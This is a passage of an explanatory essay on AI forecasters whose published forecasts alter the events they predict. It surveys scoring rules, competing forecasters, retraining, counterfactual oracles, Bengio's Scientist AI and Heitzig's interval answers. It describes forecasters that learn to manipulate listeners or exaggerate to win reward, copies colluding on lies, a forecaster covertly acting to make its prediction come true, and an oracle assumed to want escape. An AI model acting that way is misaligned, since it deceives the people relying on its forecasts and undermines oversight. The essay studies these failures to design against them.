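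The first experiment compared ordinary training with two kinds of competition. In the "exact" version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model, then scored them against each other.

The models without competition became the most accurate about the action the listener took, because they pushed the listener towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the listener's results stopped improving. With either kind of competition, both measures of accuracy and the listener's utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

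Hudson explains why influence reinforces itself in ordinary training. The less accurate a model's forecast for an action is, the more the model gains by making sure the listener doesn't take that action. Training also discourages the model from correcting the forecast if the correction would make the listener more likely to choose that action.

The second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate the listener. Hudson compared the two kinds of competition with a simpler treatment, which stopped the training signal from running through the listener's decision. All three reduced the manipulation. The dropout version of competition reduced it faster than the simpler treatment and left the listener better off. This difference was significant, but the dropout version's advantage over the exact version was not.

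The results for the exact version are almost mathematically certain. Two identical forecasts get identical scores whatever the listener does, so changing the listener's decision can't improve the difference between their scores. The remaining training signal is almost the same as if Hudson had blocked the path through the decision, and the two treatments did behave alike. The dropout results are more informative because the two forecasts differed. The main findings also held when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, had the listener average the forecasts, or used more than two forecasters.

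The listener in these experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so they don't test the theorem's most striking claim, which is about a listener who always takes the best action. The networks were also small, so the results provide little evidence about a model capable enough to reason about its rival.

### When the competition breaks down

The theorem assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the gala has a 50% chance and the raffle 45%. The first AI knows this, but the second wrongly gives the raffle 5%. If both report what they believe, the theatre holds the gala and neither earns anything. If the first AI instead announces 51% for the raffle, the theatre holds the raffle, and the first AI expects to earn 0.40² − 0.06², or about 0.156. The second AI has no reason to prevent this, because it thinks its rival's forecast is very inaccurate and so also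 expects to earn something.

The theatre loses only five percentage points here. A forecaster gains by exaggerating the raffle's chances only if the true chance is closer to the gala's 50% than to the rival's mistaken forecast, so a small disagreement can do only a little harm. Large disagreements are more worrying, and they are most likely on unfamiliar questions, where the listener most needs help.

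Two copies of one model will have nearly the same beliefs, but they will also make the same mistakes. If both overestimate the raffle, the theatre will hold it and they can learn from the result. If both wrongly give the gala a 10% chance, the theatre will hold the raffle every time and nobody will find out that the gala forecast was wrong. Believing the more favourable forecast protects the theatre only when at least one forecaster gets the good action right.

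Copies create another problem if they reason about each other, because the proof assumes that each AI treats its rival's forecast as fixed. An AI that expects its copy to match whatever forecast it makes will conclude that every forecast earns zero, so its score gives it no reason to be honest. Some of Naito and Shirado's participants may have reasoned about their boxes in a similar way.

Collusion is a problem for the same reason. Two AIs can't raise or lower their combined score by agreeing to lie, because it is always zero. If both care even slightly about which event the theatre holds, they can get their way without losing points, as long as neither defects. Defecting from the lie about the gala earns an AI 0.09, which may or may not be enough to prevent collusion. Chen and colleagues also leave out experts with interests of their own. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*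 (2011) presents rules for experts who care about the decision, but not for competing AIs.

A theatre that doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast could average the forecasts instead. Hudson proves that averaging works with two forecasters if the listener's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With more forecasters, it can fail. Suppose ten AIs all say that the gala is certain to fail and that the raffle has a 25% chance of success. Even if one of them announced that the gala was certain to succeed and the raffle certain to fail, the averages would be only 10% and 22.5%. No AI can change the decision alone, so all ten keep lying in equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) shows that the problem disappears if groups of AIs can change their forecasts together, or if the theatre occasionally leaves one AI out of the average at random.

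Competition also does nothing to stop a forecaster that can affect the outcome by means other than its forecast. An AI that says the gala is certain to succeed and then secretly buys the remaining tickets beats a rival that honestly said 50%.

Little work has followed up on joint scoring so far. Boeken and colleagues mention it as a notable way around their impossibility theorem, and published tests still seem limited to Hudson's toy environment. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes using markets to make real decisions as a generally hard problem, citing the manipulation Othman and Sandholm described as a reason. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead uses a single predictor trained on a fixed dataset, so training does not reward it for manipulating later events.

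## Training in which a forecast's effects earn nothing

Scoring rules and competition both change the forecaster's reward. Another approach keeps the ordinary Brier loss and changes how the forecaster learns from it. An AI will learn to exaggerate only if its training rewards it for changing the outcome, and many common training methods never do.

### Repeated retraining

Suppose the newspaper trains its AI on the results of last season's theatre appeals as if its forecasts had not affected them. Those results are already fixed, so the forecast with the lowest Brier loss is the share of appeals that succeeded. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, last season's forecast of 50% led to 55% of appeals succeeding, so the retrained AI forecasts 55%. Donors respond to that forecast, and 57.5% of the next season's appeals succeed. The AI's next forecast is therefore 57.5%, and the one after that is 58.75%. Each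 round halves the distance to 60%, and four rounds bring the forecast within one percentage point of it.

Retraining does not change a forecast of 60%. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this property *performative stability*. A forecast is stable if, with the world it produces held fixed, no other forecast would have a lower expected loss. For a single probability scored by the Brier loss, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

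The score-maximising forecast usually differs from the stable one. The 2020 paper illustrates this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is ½ + μ after a forecast of one half, and L is the strength of the forecast's influence, the stable forecast is μ/(1 − L) above one half and the score-maximising forecast is μ/(1 − 2L) above it. With μ = 0.08 and L = 0.2, the stable forecast is 60% and the score-maximising forecast is 63.3%, the same figures as for the theatre with less impressionable donors.

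Companies often retrain their models, usually because the world has changed since the old data were collected and the forecasts have become less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors showed that retraining can also lead to honest forecasts. For a probability and the Brier loss, their condition for guaranteed convergence is that L is below 1. Without such a limit, retraining may never settle. In the pandemic example, where policy makers act on any forecast above one half, an AI that starts by forecasting 0% switches to 100% when retrained, then back to 0%, and so on.

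For the bank, retraining does settle, on 10% if the first forecast was below 60% and on 90% if it was above. Suppose the AI's first forecast equals the share of troubled banks in its archive that had runs. If the archive covers a decade in which that share was 55%, retraining lowers the forecast to 10%, but if it covers a worse decade, with 65%, retraining raises the forecast to 90%.

Nothing in this training favours a run or rewards the AI for influencing depositors. The training leads to an honest forecast, but when several forecasts would be honest, the archive determines which one the AI reaches. Luck can also determine this. If the AI forecasts 55% and then retrains on a hundred banks, there is about a 9% chance that more than 60 of them will have had runs, and one such batch is enough to start the forecast moving towards 90%.

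### When the effect gets back into training

The expected Brier loss of a public forecast changes with p at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is the pull towards accuracy, and the second is the reward for influence that makes exaggeration pay.

Ordinary gradient training on recorded outcomes follows only the first term, because it treats each outcome as a fixed number, even when the outcome was recorded after the AI published its forecast.

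Training by trial and error brings the second term back. Suppose the AI publishes 55% for half the appeals and 65% for the other half, and training reinforces whichever forecast has the lower loss. The expected loss is 0.245 for 55% and 0.235 for 65%, so the AI learns to give the higher forecast. Higher forecasts continue to have lower expected loss all the way to 100%, so training keeps pushing the forecast up.

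A small procedural change removes this advantage. A popular training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has a model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. Suppose the AI drafts both 55% and 65% for one appeal, the newspaper prints the average, and both drafts are scored on the result. The appeal has a 60% chance of success, and both drafts have the same expected loss. Neither gets credit for making the appeal more predictable, because they share the same appeal. That shared outcome is the only change from before, since the public and the scoring rule are the same.

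### How developers train forecasters in 2026

The forecasting agents described in 2026 mostly learn from events that are already over. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. The model ran its own web searches, and filters removed material from after each question's cutoff date. Training improved its calibration by 30–40% and cut its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. Turtel and colleagues also used news events that had already resolved. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 training samples and 2,000 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It rewarded correct answers as well as good probabilities, because the Brier score alone is a weak measure of correctness when a model has low confidence.

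The care about dates is meant to stop the agent from looking up the answer. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for forecasting agents, withholds both the outcomes and the market's probabilities. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecaster around off-the-shelf models and tested it on past questions. Even with four layers of protection against leaks, 1.5% of the search results it kept contained later information. These precautions also incidentally prevent the forecast from affecting the outcome, since nobody in 2025 could react to a forecast that a model made in 2026.

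*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) also describes an exception, *FutureWorld*, which trains on questions that are still open. FutureWorld uses GRPO and scores every attempt at a question against the same outcome. By the argument above, it should give little reward for influence even if somebody acted on one of the forecasts.

Other designs would be less safe on open questions. *AlphaBet* adds up an agent's rewards over several forecasting dates for the same event. This is harmless for past events, but for open ones, an early forecast that made the predicted outcome more likely would make the later forecasts easier, raising the agent's total reward.

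### Influence that nobody trained for

Keeping the second term out of the gradient may not be enough. Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to seek influence anyway:

1. The model searches through possible forecasts, by design or as a learned habit, and picks the one with the best expected score.
2. Some pressure other than gradient descent selects among models, such as economic competition.
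3. The model learns only from historical data, and then goes into use where it knows that it can affect the outcome.
4. Developers create powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradients.

The third is a problem for everyone who trains on resolved questions. One model might report what it expects to happen, and another might report whatever will score best. A forecast can't influence a past event, so on resolved questions both models give the same forecast and get the same score. Their forecasts differ only once people read them and can act on them. This is no reason to expect training to produce the second model, but the training scores can't rule it out.

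In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the second route experimentally. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* from a learner that would not pick up the behaviour however long it trained, and *revealed* to one that would. A learner may still fail to *pursue* a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

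A simple test can distinguish hidden incentives from revealed ones. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes all of the first number's variance on the next round, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

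Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their settings. This could lead to high failure rates, although the loss was the same and each copy still learned by gradient descent. Copies that happened to change the world in ways that made their task easier scored better, so they were copied more often.

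The same pattern appeared in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. The simulation's design guaranteed some shift, so the experiment shows only that population-based training made it worse.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its surroundings more predictable soon leaves them to another learner. It worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. It also wouldn't help with the theatre appeal, because it removes the benefit of influencing later rounds, while the newspaper's AI gains from influencing the outcome its forecast is scored against.

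### The Predict-O-Matic exchange

In 2019, writers on the AI Alignment Forum argued about whether a predictor would find self-fulfilling forecasts without anyone asking it to. Abram Demski started the exchange with "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story in which an engineer points out that a prediction machine's answer isn't separate from the observation it expects. If the machine takes its own answer as given, that answer has a probability of one.

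John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine has no access to its answer while it is still working it out. Learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, he argued, so the machine would not give itself a special place in its model of the world. He compared it with a stock analyst who believes that a company is overvalued. The analyst realises that publishing this would make investors sell, after which it would no longer be true, and so looks for a column that will still be right after people have read it. A machine that merely predicts has no reason to take the extra step of searching for such an answer.

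Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments, though neither he nor Maxwell had experimental evidence. Hubinger argued that a machine that models itself would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the world. Because training favours simple models, he expected the two copies to merge. Maxwell answered that a model doesn't automatically know how it works, any more than people are born knowing neuroscience.

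Lukas Finnveden agreed that a machine trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes would behave as Maxwell described. But if the machine makes predictions about the real future and training scores them by what happens next, versions that find self-consistent answers will score better and be kept. Maxwell replied that this sounded like reinforcement learning, which he hadn't had in mind. Finnveden worried that developers might train a machine on the results of its own predictions while believing they were training it on a fixed set of past data.

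Two other comments described how a machine could gradually come to make self-fulfilling forecasts without any search. Demski imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and the forecasts that work best as suggestions come to predominate.

Vanessa Kosoy gave a small model of the same thing. A machine announces either A or B, choosing at random according to the probability it assigns to each. Announcing A makes A happen 99% of the time, and announcing B always makes B happen. The machine doesn't model the effect of its announcements and only tracks how often each outcome occurs. When it announces each half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it starts to announce B slightly more often and ends up announcing B every time.

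In the terms used for the bank, the chance of B is 0.01 + 0.99p, where p is how often the machine announces B, and the only self-consistent value is 1. So repeated retraining is working as it should here. Still, the world has become perfectly predictable without any reward for predictability. Taking influence out of the training signal prevents exaggeration, but the forecaster can still have large effects.

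Maxwell later conceded another case, in which a machine with no model of itself might still learn that some predictor is nearly always right. To forecast events that depend on the predictor's prediction, the machine has to work out what that prediction will be, and only one that is correct given its own effects would fit the predictor's record.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit LawZero, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out a detailed plan for training a forecaster without rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts. They call the design Scientist AI.

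They define an honest predictor as one that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers depend on its starting assumptions, the kind of model it is and its data, and never on a preference about what the answers will cause, so it can be honest and still be wrong. Unlike a predictive definition, which judges a statement by its effect on the listener, this one judges it by how it was produced. An AI that announces 100% for the theatre appeal because the announcement will raise its score is therefore dishonest, however much it improves readers' forecasts. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is not enough to check for this kind of honesty, so someone also has to vouch for the training.

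#### Text as claims that someone made

A language model trained on ordinary text learns what people say, including how they flatter, bluff and pursue their goals. The Scientist AI would instead learn from records labelled by type. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are labelled as facts, and almost everything else as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, "The bank is sound" becomes "the bank's chairman said in March that the bank was sound".

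To explain that record, the predictor must consider the possibility that the bank really was sound. This trains it to assign probabilities to the claim itself, so developers can later ask about the bank rather than the chairman. This addresses the problem that Friedl and colleagues described, in which an AI gets the highest score by answering as its evaluator would. Bengio and colleagues say that it is only a partial solution, because a network could encode knowledge that it never puts into words. They also specify what the labelling must achieve but don't supply a program that does it.

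#### Consequence-invariant training

The central rule is that nothing that shapes the predictor may depend on what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. This covers the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and its target is the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach from that dataset. It may learn to forecast the effects of its own forecasts, as long as neither training nor selection favors a version because its forecasts have better effects.

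A formal version of the rule requires that training would go the same way if equally likely futures swapped places. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this symmetry with a marker on a number line. At each step, the marker moves right with the probability that the predictor announces, as long as it is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the marker towards +10 from either side without making an inaccurate forecast. A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this, because it has to treat −10 exactly as it treats +10. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry also offers the bank little protection, because a bank run and a quiet month aren't mirror images of each other.

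Dividing the work between two programs protects the bank. The predictor treats a published forecast as an action and estimates what would follow from it. It might estimate a 15.8% chance of a run if the newspaper prints 20%, and a 10% chance if it prints 10%. In effect, it reports the response function. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for numbers that would still be correct after publication and chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If no such number exists, it can pick the one that comes closest.

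A guardrail then compares each candidate forecast with printing nothing, and blocks it if the predicted increase in the odds of some specified harm is too large. With no forecast, the bank has a 20% chance of a run, or odds of one to four. Printing 10% lowers those odds, printing 60% multiplies them by six, and printing 90% multiplies them by 36. A guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block both 60% and 90%. The choice between 10% and 90% therefore follows a written rule that others can criticise, whereas under repeated retraining it depends on what happened to be in the archive.

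### The safety bound

The rule removes the reward for steering, but training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if using it, guardrail included, raises the odds of a specified harm beyond a chosen limit. Their main theorem says that, at any point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst group when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but the bound is reassuring only if R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either of them.

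The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes coordination. In one example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 risky moments with each of 100 users. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000.

The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and it isn't very reassuring, because it depends almost entirely on assuming that the mistakes are independent. A single false belief, such as that agreeing with users never hurts them, could produce all 10,000 at once. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, and the paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

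They argue that C should be small because training contains no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so any concentration on dangerous predictors would have to be a coincidence. As a test, they propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it.

Several further assumptions matter for forecasts:

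- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions in order to steer what happens later.
- The ideal Bayesian forecaster would itself be safe behind the guardrail. This is not automatic, since many releases that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one.
- The harm requires many mistakes that fit together, or very large ones.

The last assumption leaves the bank at risk. A predictor that wrongly predicted that publishing 90% would calm depositors could cause a run with that one forecast. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes like this from their guarantee.

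### Selecting the forecaster by its record

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a useful AI has to run searches, use tools and learn from the results, which sounds like an agent with goals. They reply that the scaffold can act while the predictor only answers questions. But they accept that this argument no longer applies if developers train the predictor itself on feedback from its own actions.

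Another objection is that a capable system trained to reduce prediction error may learn to influence the world, particularly if developers choose among saved versions by how well they forecast after release. The reply is that the rule forbids choosing versions this way, since developers may compare them only on measures computed from fixed data. If developers later observe what followed a published forecast, they may add that outcome as an ordinary record to a larger dataset for the next training run.

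This allows a more careful form of repeated retraining. If a bank run followed a forecast of 90%, plain retraining would count the run as evidence that banks are fragile. A predictor that treats the forecast as one of the causes could instead learn from the same run how depositors respond to forecasts.

The rule is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the newspaper tests two versions of its AI on 100 theatre appeals each. One honestly announces 60% every time, and the other always announces 100%. The second will have the better Brier score about five times in six. An editor who keeps the version with the better score has selected for influence, even if both versions trained only on old data and no gradient passed through a donor's decision.

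Editors could do the same thing by switching suppliers. A company whose honest forecaster keeps losing customers to a rival with a better record will be tempted to change its design. Hudson lists this kind of economic competition, and rules about training code don't cover it. Buyers could limit their comparisons to past events, or to events like the weather that no forecast can change, but then they would not be testing forecasters on forecasts that can affect the outcome.

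## Counterfactual questions and interval answers

Buyers could test forecasters on live events without rewarding influence if some forecasts never reached the public. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) builds a complete design on this idea, called a *counterfactual oracle*. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions, and a counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody heard its forecast.

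### One episode

Suppose the theatre's appeal has a 55% chance of success if the newspaper prints nothing. As before, the chance becomes f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p if the newspaper prints p. An episode runs as follows:

1. The AI writes down its forecast, which nobody reads yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the forecast. Erasure is rare, perhaps one time in a hundred.
3. If the forecast survives, the AI gets a reward of zero and the newspaper switches it off. Only then does the newspaper print the forecast.
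4. If the draw erases the forecast, no human ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the result of the appeal and rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule.

Only erased forecasts can earn a reward, and after an erasure the appeal has a 55% chance of success whatever the AI wrote. The best forecast is therefore 55%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.2475. Writing 100% had the lowest expected loss when donors read every forecast, but its expected loss is now 0.45.

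An AI can gain reward by influencing the world only if its answer affects the world and the world affects its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses causal diagrams to show that every episode lacks one of these links. The reward is zero whenever people read the answer, and it depends on what happens next only when nobody does. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) suggests that the same approach could remove bad incentives in many other settings.

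As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape its confinement, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to let it out. Even this AI has no reason to give such an answer, because its episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

### What the erasure requires

The automatic system still receives the erased forecast, so the AI must not be able to manipulate that system. The AI also must not know the result of the draw in advance. If it knew people would read its forecast, any forecast it gave would earn zero, and it would have no reason to be accurate. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar precaution for other kinds of training, in which developers wait until the system has answered and then randomly choose which cases to score.

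The AI's objective must cover only the current episode. Otherwise it could use a published forecast to win the theatre loyal donors, whose regular gifts would make the result easier to predict the next time a forecast is erased.

The automatic system also needs an outcome to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answers are informative only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the forecast.

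Finally, the method requires that nobody respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. Suppose the newspaper reran the AI until a forecast wasn't erased. Each erased forecast would then be scored on what happened after donors read a later one, so the AI would have to predict the later forecast's effect. If every run gives the same answer, that answer must satisfy f(p) = p, so the theatre's forecast would be 60%. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% would all be possible again. Two newspapers with separate random draws have a similar problem, since one may publish its forecast on the day the other's is erased.

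### The cost in training data

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5.

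The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict profits in a world without forecasts.

The network learned only from erased episodes, so the method needs many forecasts when erasures are rare. Afifi and colleagues had about 2,100 past questions. Collecting that many erased episodes would take about 210,000 forecasts if one in a hundred were erased. Developers could do most of the training on past events and use erasures only for the rest, but readers would still go without some forecasts, including some important warnings.

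*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the AI's model of the world. The AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and people then read every answer. This keeps the forecasts that the original design would erase, but it removes the real episodes in which nobody reads the answer, which would show whether the AI's predictions are right.

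### The reader is not in that world

The forecast that the appeal has a 55% chance of success is correct if nobody reads it, but the chance rises to 57.5% once donors have read it. Heitzig objects that a counterfactual question rests on an assumption that is false for anyone who reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

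The gap is small in the theatre example, but it can reach 100 percentage points. In the pandemic example, if policy makers receive no forecast, they do nothing, and a large number of cases is certain. A counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts 100%. The policy makers read this and introduce social distancing, which prevents the large number of cases.

That forecast was completely wrong, but it did what the policy makers needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A reader who knows that "100%" assumes nobody acts on the forecast has learned something true and useful. But a hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare needs to know what will happen after the policy makers have read the forecast.

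Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if its best answer is the same whether or not people read it. For example, the answer to "Is the appeal more likely to succeed than fail?" is yes whether the chance of success is 55% or 57.5%. They say these questions suit another of their designs, in which people read every answer but the AI may choose only from a short list. That design works worst for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

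### Replies from the Scientist AI researchers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early description of the Scientist AI, proposes asking the AI counterfactual questions. The AI estimates the probability of an event assuming that its own output has no influence, for example because someone deletes the output immediately. Heitzig attributes the idea of asking only such questions partly to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper is about bounding the probability of harm and doesn't propose them.

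*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises a different problem with these questions. If the assumption contradicts everything the AI has learned, it has probability zero, and the probability of anything given that assumption is zero divided by zero. Any answer then fits, so the AI can again choose which answer to give. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures avoid this, because forecasts in their design sometimes do go unread.

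As a safeguard, a second copy of the AI can estimate whether showing people the answer would cause harm. This copy does consider what happens if people read the answer, but it doesn't correct the number, so the theatre's donors would still read 55%.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask instead what the probability would be if the AI were to answer q. Asking this for several values of q gives the response function. Heitzig's objection doesn't apply to this version, because one of these hypothetical answers can be the one that people read.

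It leaves two difficulties. The first is getting accurate answers to such questions, which Fornasiere and colleagues say is an open problem. The newspaper prints only one forecast, so nobody observes what would have followed from the others. The second is choosing a forecast when several would be self-consistent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, the rule would select 60% for the bank, and a run would be more likely than not.

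### An answer with several numbers in it

Heitzig still asks about the world in which people read the answer, but he changes the form of the answer. In his startup example, 10%, 80% and 90% were all self-consistent. He proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one of these, with the set determined by a rule that leaves the AI no choice.

To do this, the response function has to take sets as input. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the AI announces the set C. If the AI declines to answer, C is the empty set and f(C) is the *baseline*, which Heitzig puts at 40% for the startup.

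An obvious requirement is that f(C) should be in C. But 10% alone and 90% alone both meet this requirement. They have no number in common, so there is no single smallest acceptable answer, and Heitzig wants to avoid choosing between them. "Anything from 0% to 100%" also always meets the requirement.

Heitzig therefore considers what readers may do with the answer. An investor who hears "10% to 90%" might decide that the top of the range is more plausible and act as if the AI had said "85% to 90%". Nothing in the answer rules this out, so whatever happens as a result should still be in the original range. Heitzig requires this for every narrower reading C′, and also requires that the set contain nothing else:

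C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The empty set is a subset of every set, so one permitted reading is to act as if the AI had said nothing. Every acceptable answer therefore includes the baseline. An answer of 10% alone no longer qualifies, because it leaves out the 40% baseline.

### Why there is a smallest answer

A set is *safe* if every narrower reading of it leads to a probability inside it. The full range from 0% to 100% is safe, so at least one safe set exists.

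The numbers that two safe sets have in common also form a safe set. Any narrower reading of this overlap is also a narrower reading of both original sets, so the resulting probability lies in both and therefore in the overlap. The same argument works for any number of sets, so the overlap of all the safe sets is the smallest safe set. It isn't empty, because every safe set contains the baseline.

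Every number in the smallest safe set results from some reading of that set. If some numbers did not, we could remove them and get a smaller set. Every reading of the smaller set is also a reading of the original, so it results in one of the numbers we kept. The smaller set would therefore also be safe, which contradicts the original being the smallest safe set.

Heitzig gets this result from the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Unlike the fixed-point theorem that Grunberg and Modigliani used, this theorem doesn't require a continuous response, so an answer exists even when no single forecast would be correct.

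### From the baseline to the equilibrium

These sets can have gaps. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, ambiguity unsettles people and pulls the outcome back towards the baseline, so the smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points such as 31% and 40%. Heitzig therefore also considers a version in which the answer must be an interval, even though that interval may include numbers that no reading produces.

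The interval takes a simple form under three conditions:

- The response to single forecasts has no jumps.
- A higher forecast never makes the event less likely.
- Announcing a range never has an effect outside the range of effects that the single numbers in it would have.

The interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated adjustment would reach from there. For the theatre, the baseline is 55% and adjustment leads to 60%, so the answer is "55% to 60%". The response f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p meets the first two conditions. The third depends on how donors react to ranges, and holds if they treat a range like its midpoint.

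Every row of the table relies on that assumption. The traffic row describes hypothetical drivers who avoid a road when they expect a jam, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

| Event | Baseline | Self-consistent forecasts | Interval | Chance after announcing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre appeal | 55% | 60% | 55–60% | 59% |
| Bank run | 20% | 10%, 60%, 90% | 10–20% | 12% |
| Bank run, weaker bank | 59% | 10%, 60%, 90% | 10–59% | 29% |
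| Bank run, slightly weaker still | 61% | 10%, 60%, 90% | 61–90% | 78% |
| Traffic jam | 70% | 60% | 55–70% | 59% |
| Many pandemic cases | 100% | none | 0–100% | 100% |

(The bank's response falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.7%, which breaks the second condition but doesn't change these intervals.)

The traffic example violates the second condition. A forecast of 70% lowers the chance of a jam to 55%, so the interval extends past the self-consistent forecast of 60%. In the pandemic example, an interval exists but is uninformative because it covers the full range. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer covers the full range only when every acceptable answer does.

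### What a listener can do with an interval

A builder who will start work if the theatre's appeal has at least a 50% chance of succeeding can rely on "55% to 60%", since the whole interval is above 50%. A builder who needs 58% can't tell from the interval whether to start. A regulator who steps in when the risk of a run exceeds 15% has the same difficulty with "10% to 20%", but could use the upper end. Heitzig suggests a similar rule for guardrails, which could allow an action, block it or refer it to someone else depending on the upper estimate of harm.

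The interval doesn't guarantee that a more specific estimate within it is accurate. If donors settle on 55%, the chance becomes 57.5%, which is inside the interval but differs from their estimate.

The theatre example also shows that the interval can be less informative than necessary. Only one forecast, 60%, is self-consistent, so the AI has no others to choose from, and printing it would be exactly right. Heitzig's rule widens the answer to include 55% because readers might ignore the forecast. The interval shrinks to a single number when nobody's behaviour depends on the answer.

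Intervals can also leave out possibilities a listener would want to know about. If the startup's investors met the third condition, the founder would hear "10% to 40%" and never learn that 90% could also come true. Heitzig offers an alternative rule that includes the baseline and every self-consistent forecast, which would give "10% to 90%". He calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision, and the designers have to make it, not the AI.

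### Scoring a range

An appeal either succeeds or fails, so a single result can't show whether its probability of success was between 55% and 60%. Even if we could find out the probability, a score that rewarded intervals for containing it would always give "0% to 100%" full marks. The score would also have to penalise width, and the AI would then have a reason to report a narrower range than it believed whenever the reward for narrowness outweighed the risk of missing the true probability. The forecast-improvement formula is also hard to apply to ranges, because it requires the single probability that the listener took from the message.

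Heitzig avoids the problem by never scoring the interval. As in the Scientist AI, a network predicts what would follow each possible announcement and a separate program uses those predictions, in this case to calculate the interval. The predictions are ordinary probabilities, so a proper scoring rule can score them. The network's training must not depend on which interval the program calculates, since otherwise the network could learn to steer the program toward intervals that make events predictable.

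As with Fornasiere and colleagues' questions, outcomes can test a prediction about an announcement only if the newspaper makes that announcement. Heitzig lists this as an open question. The baseline is especially hard to test because it describes what happens when the newspaper prints nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erased episodes would provide the missing data.

### The influence remains

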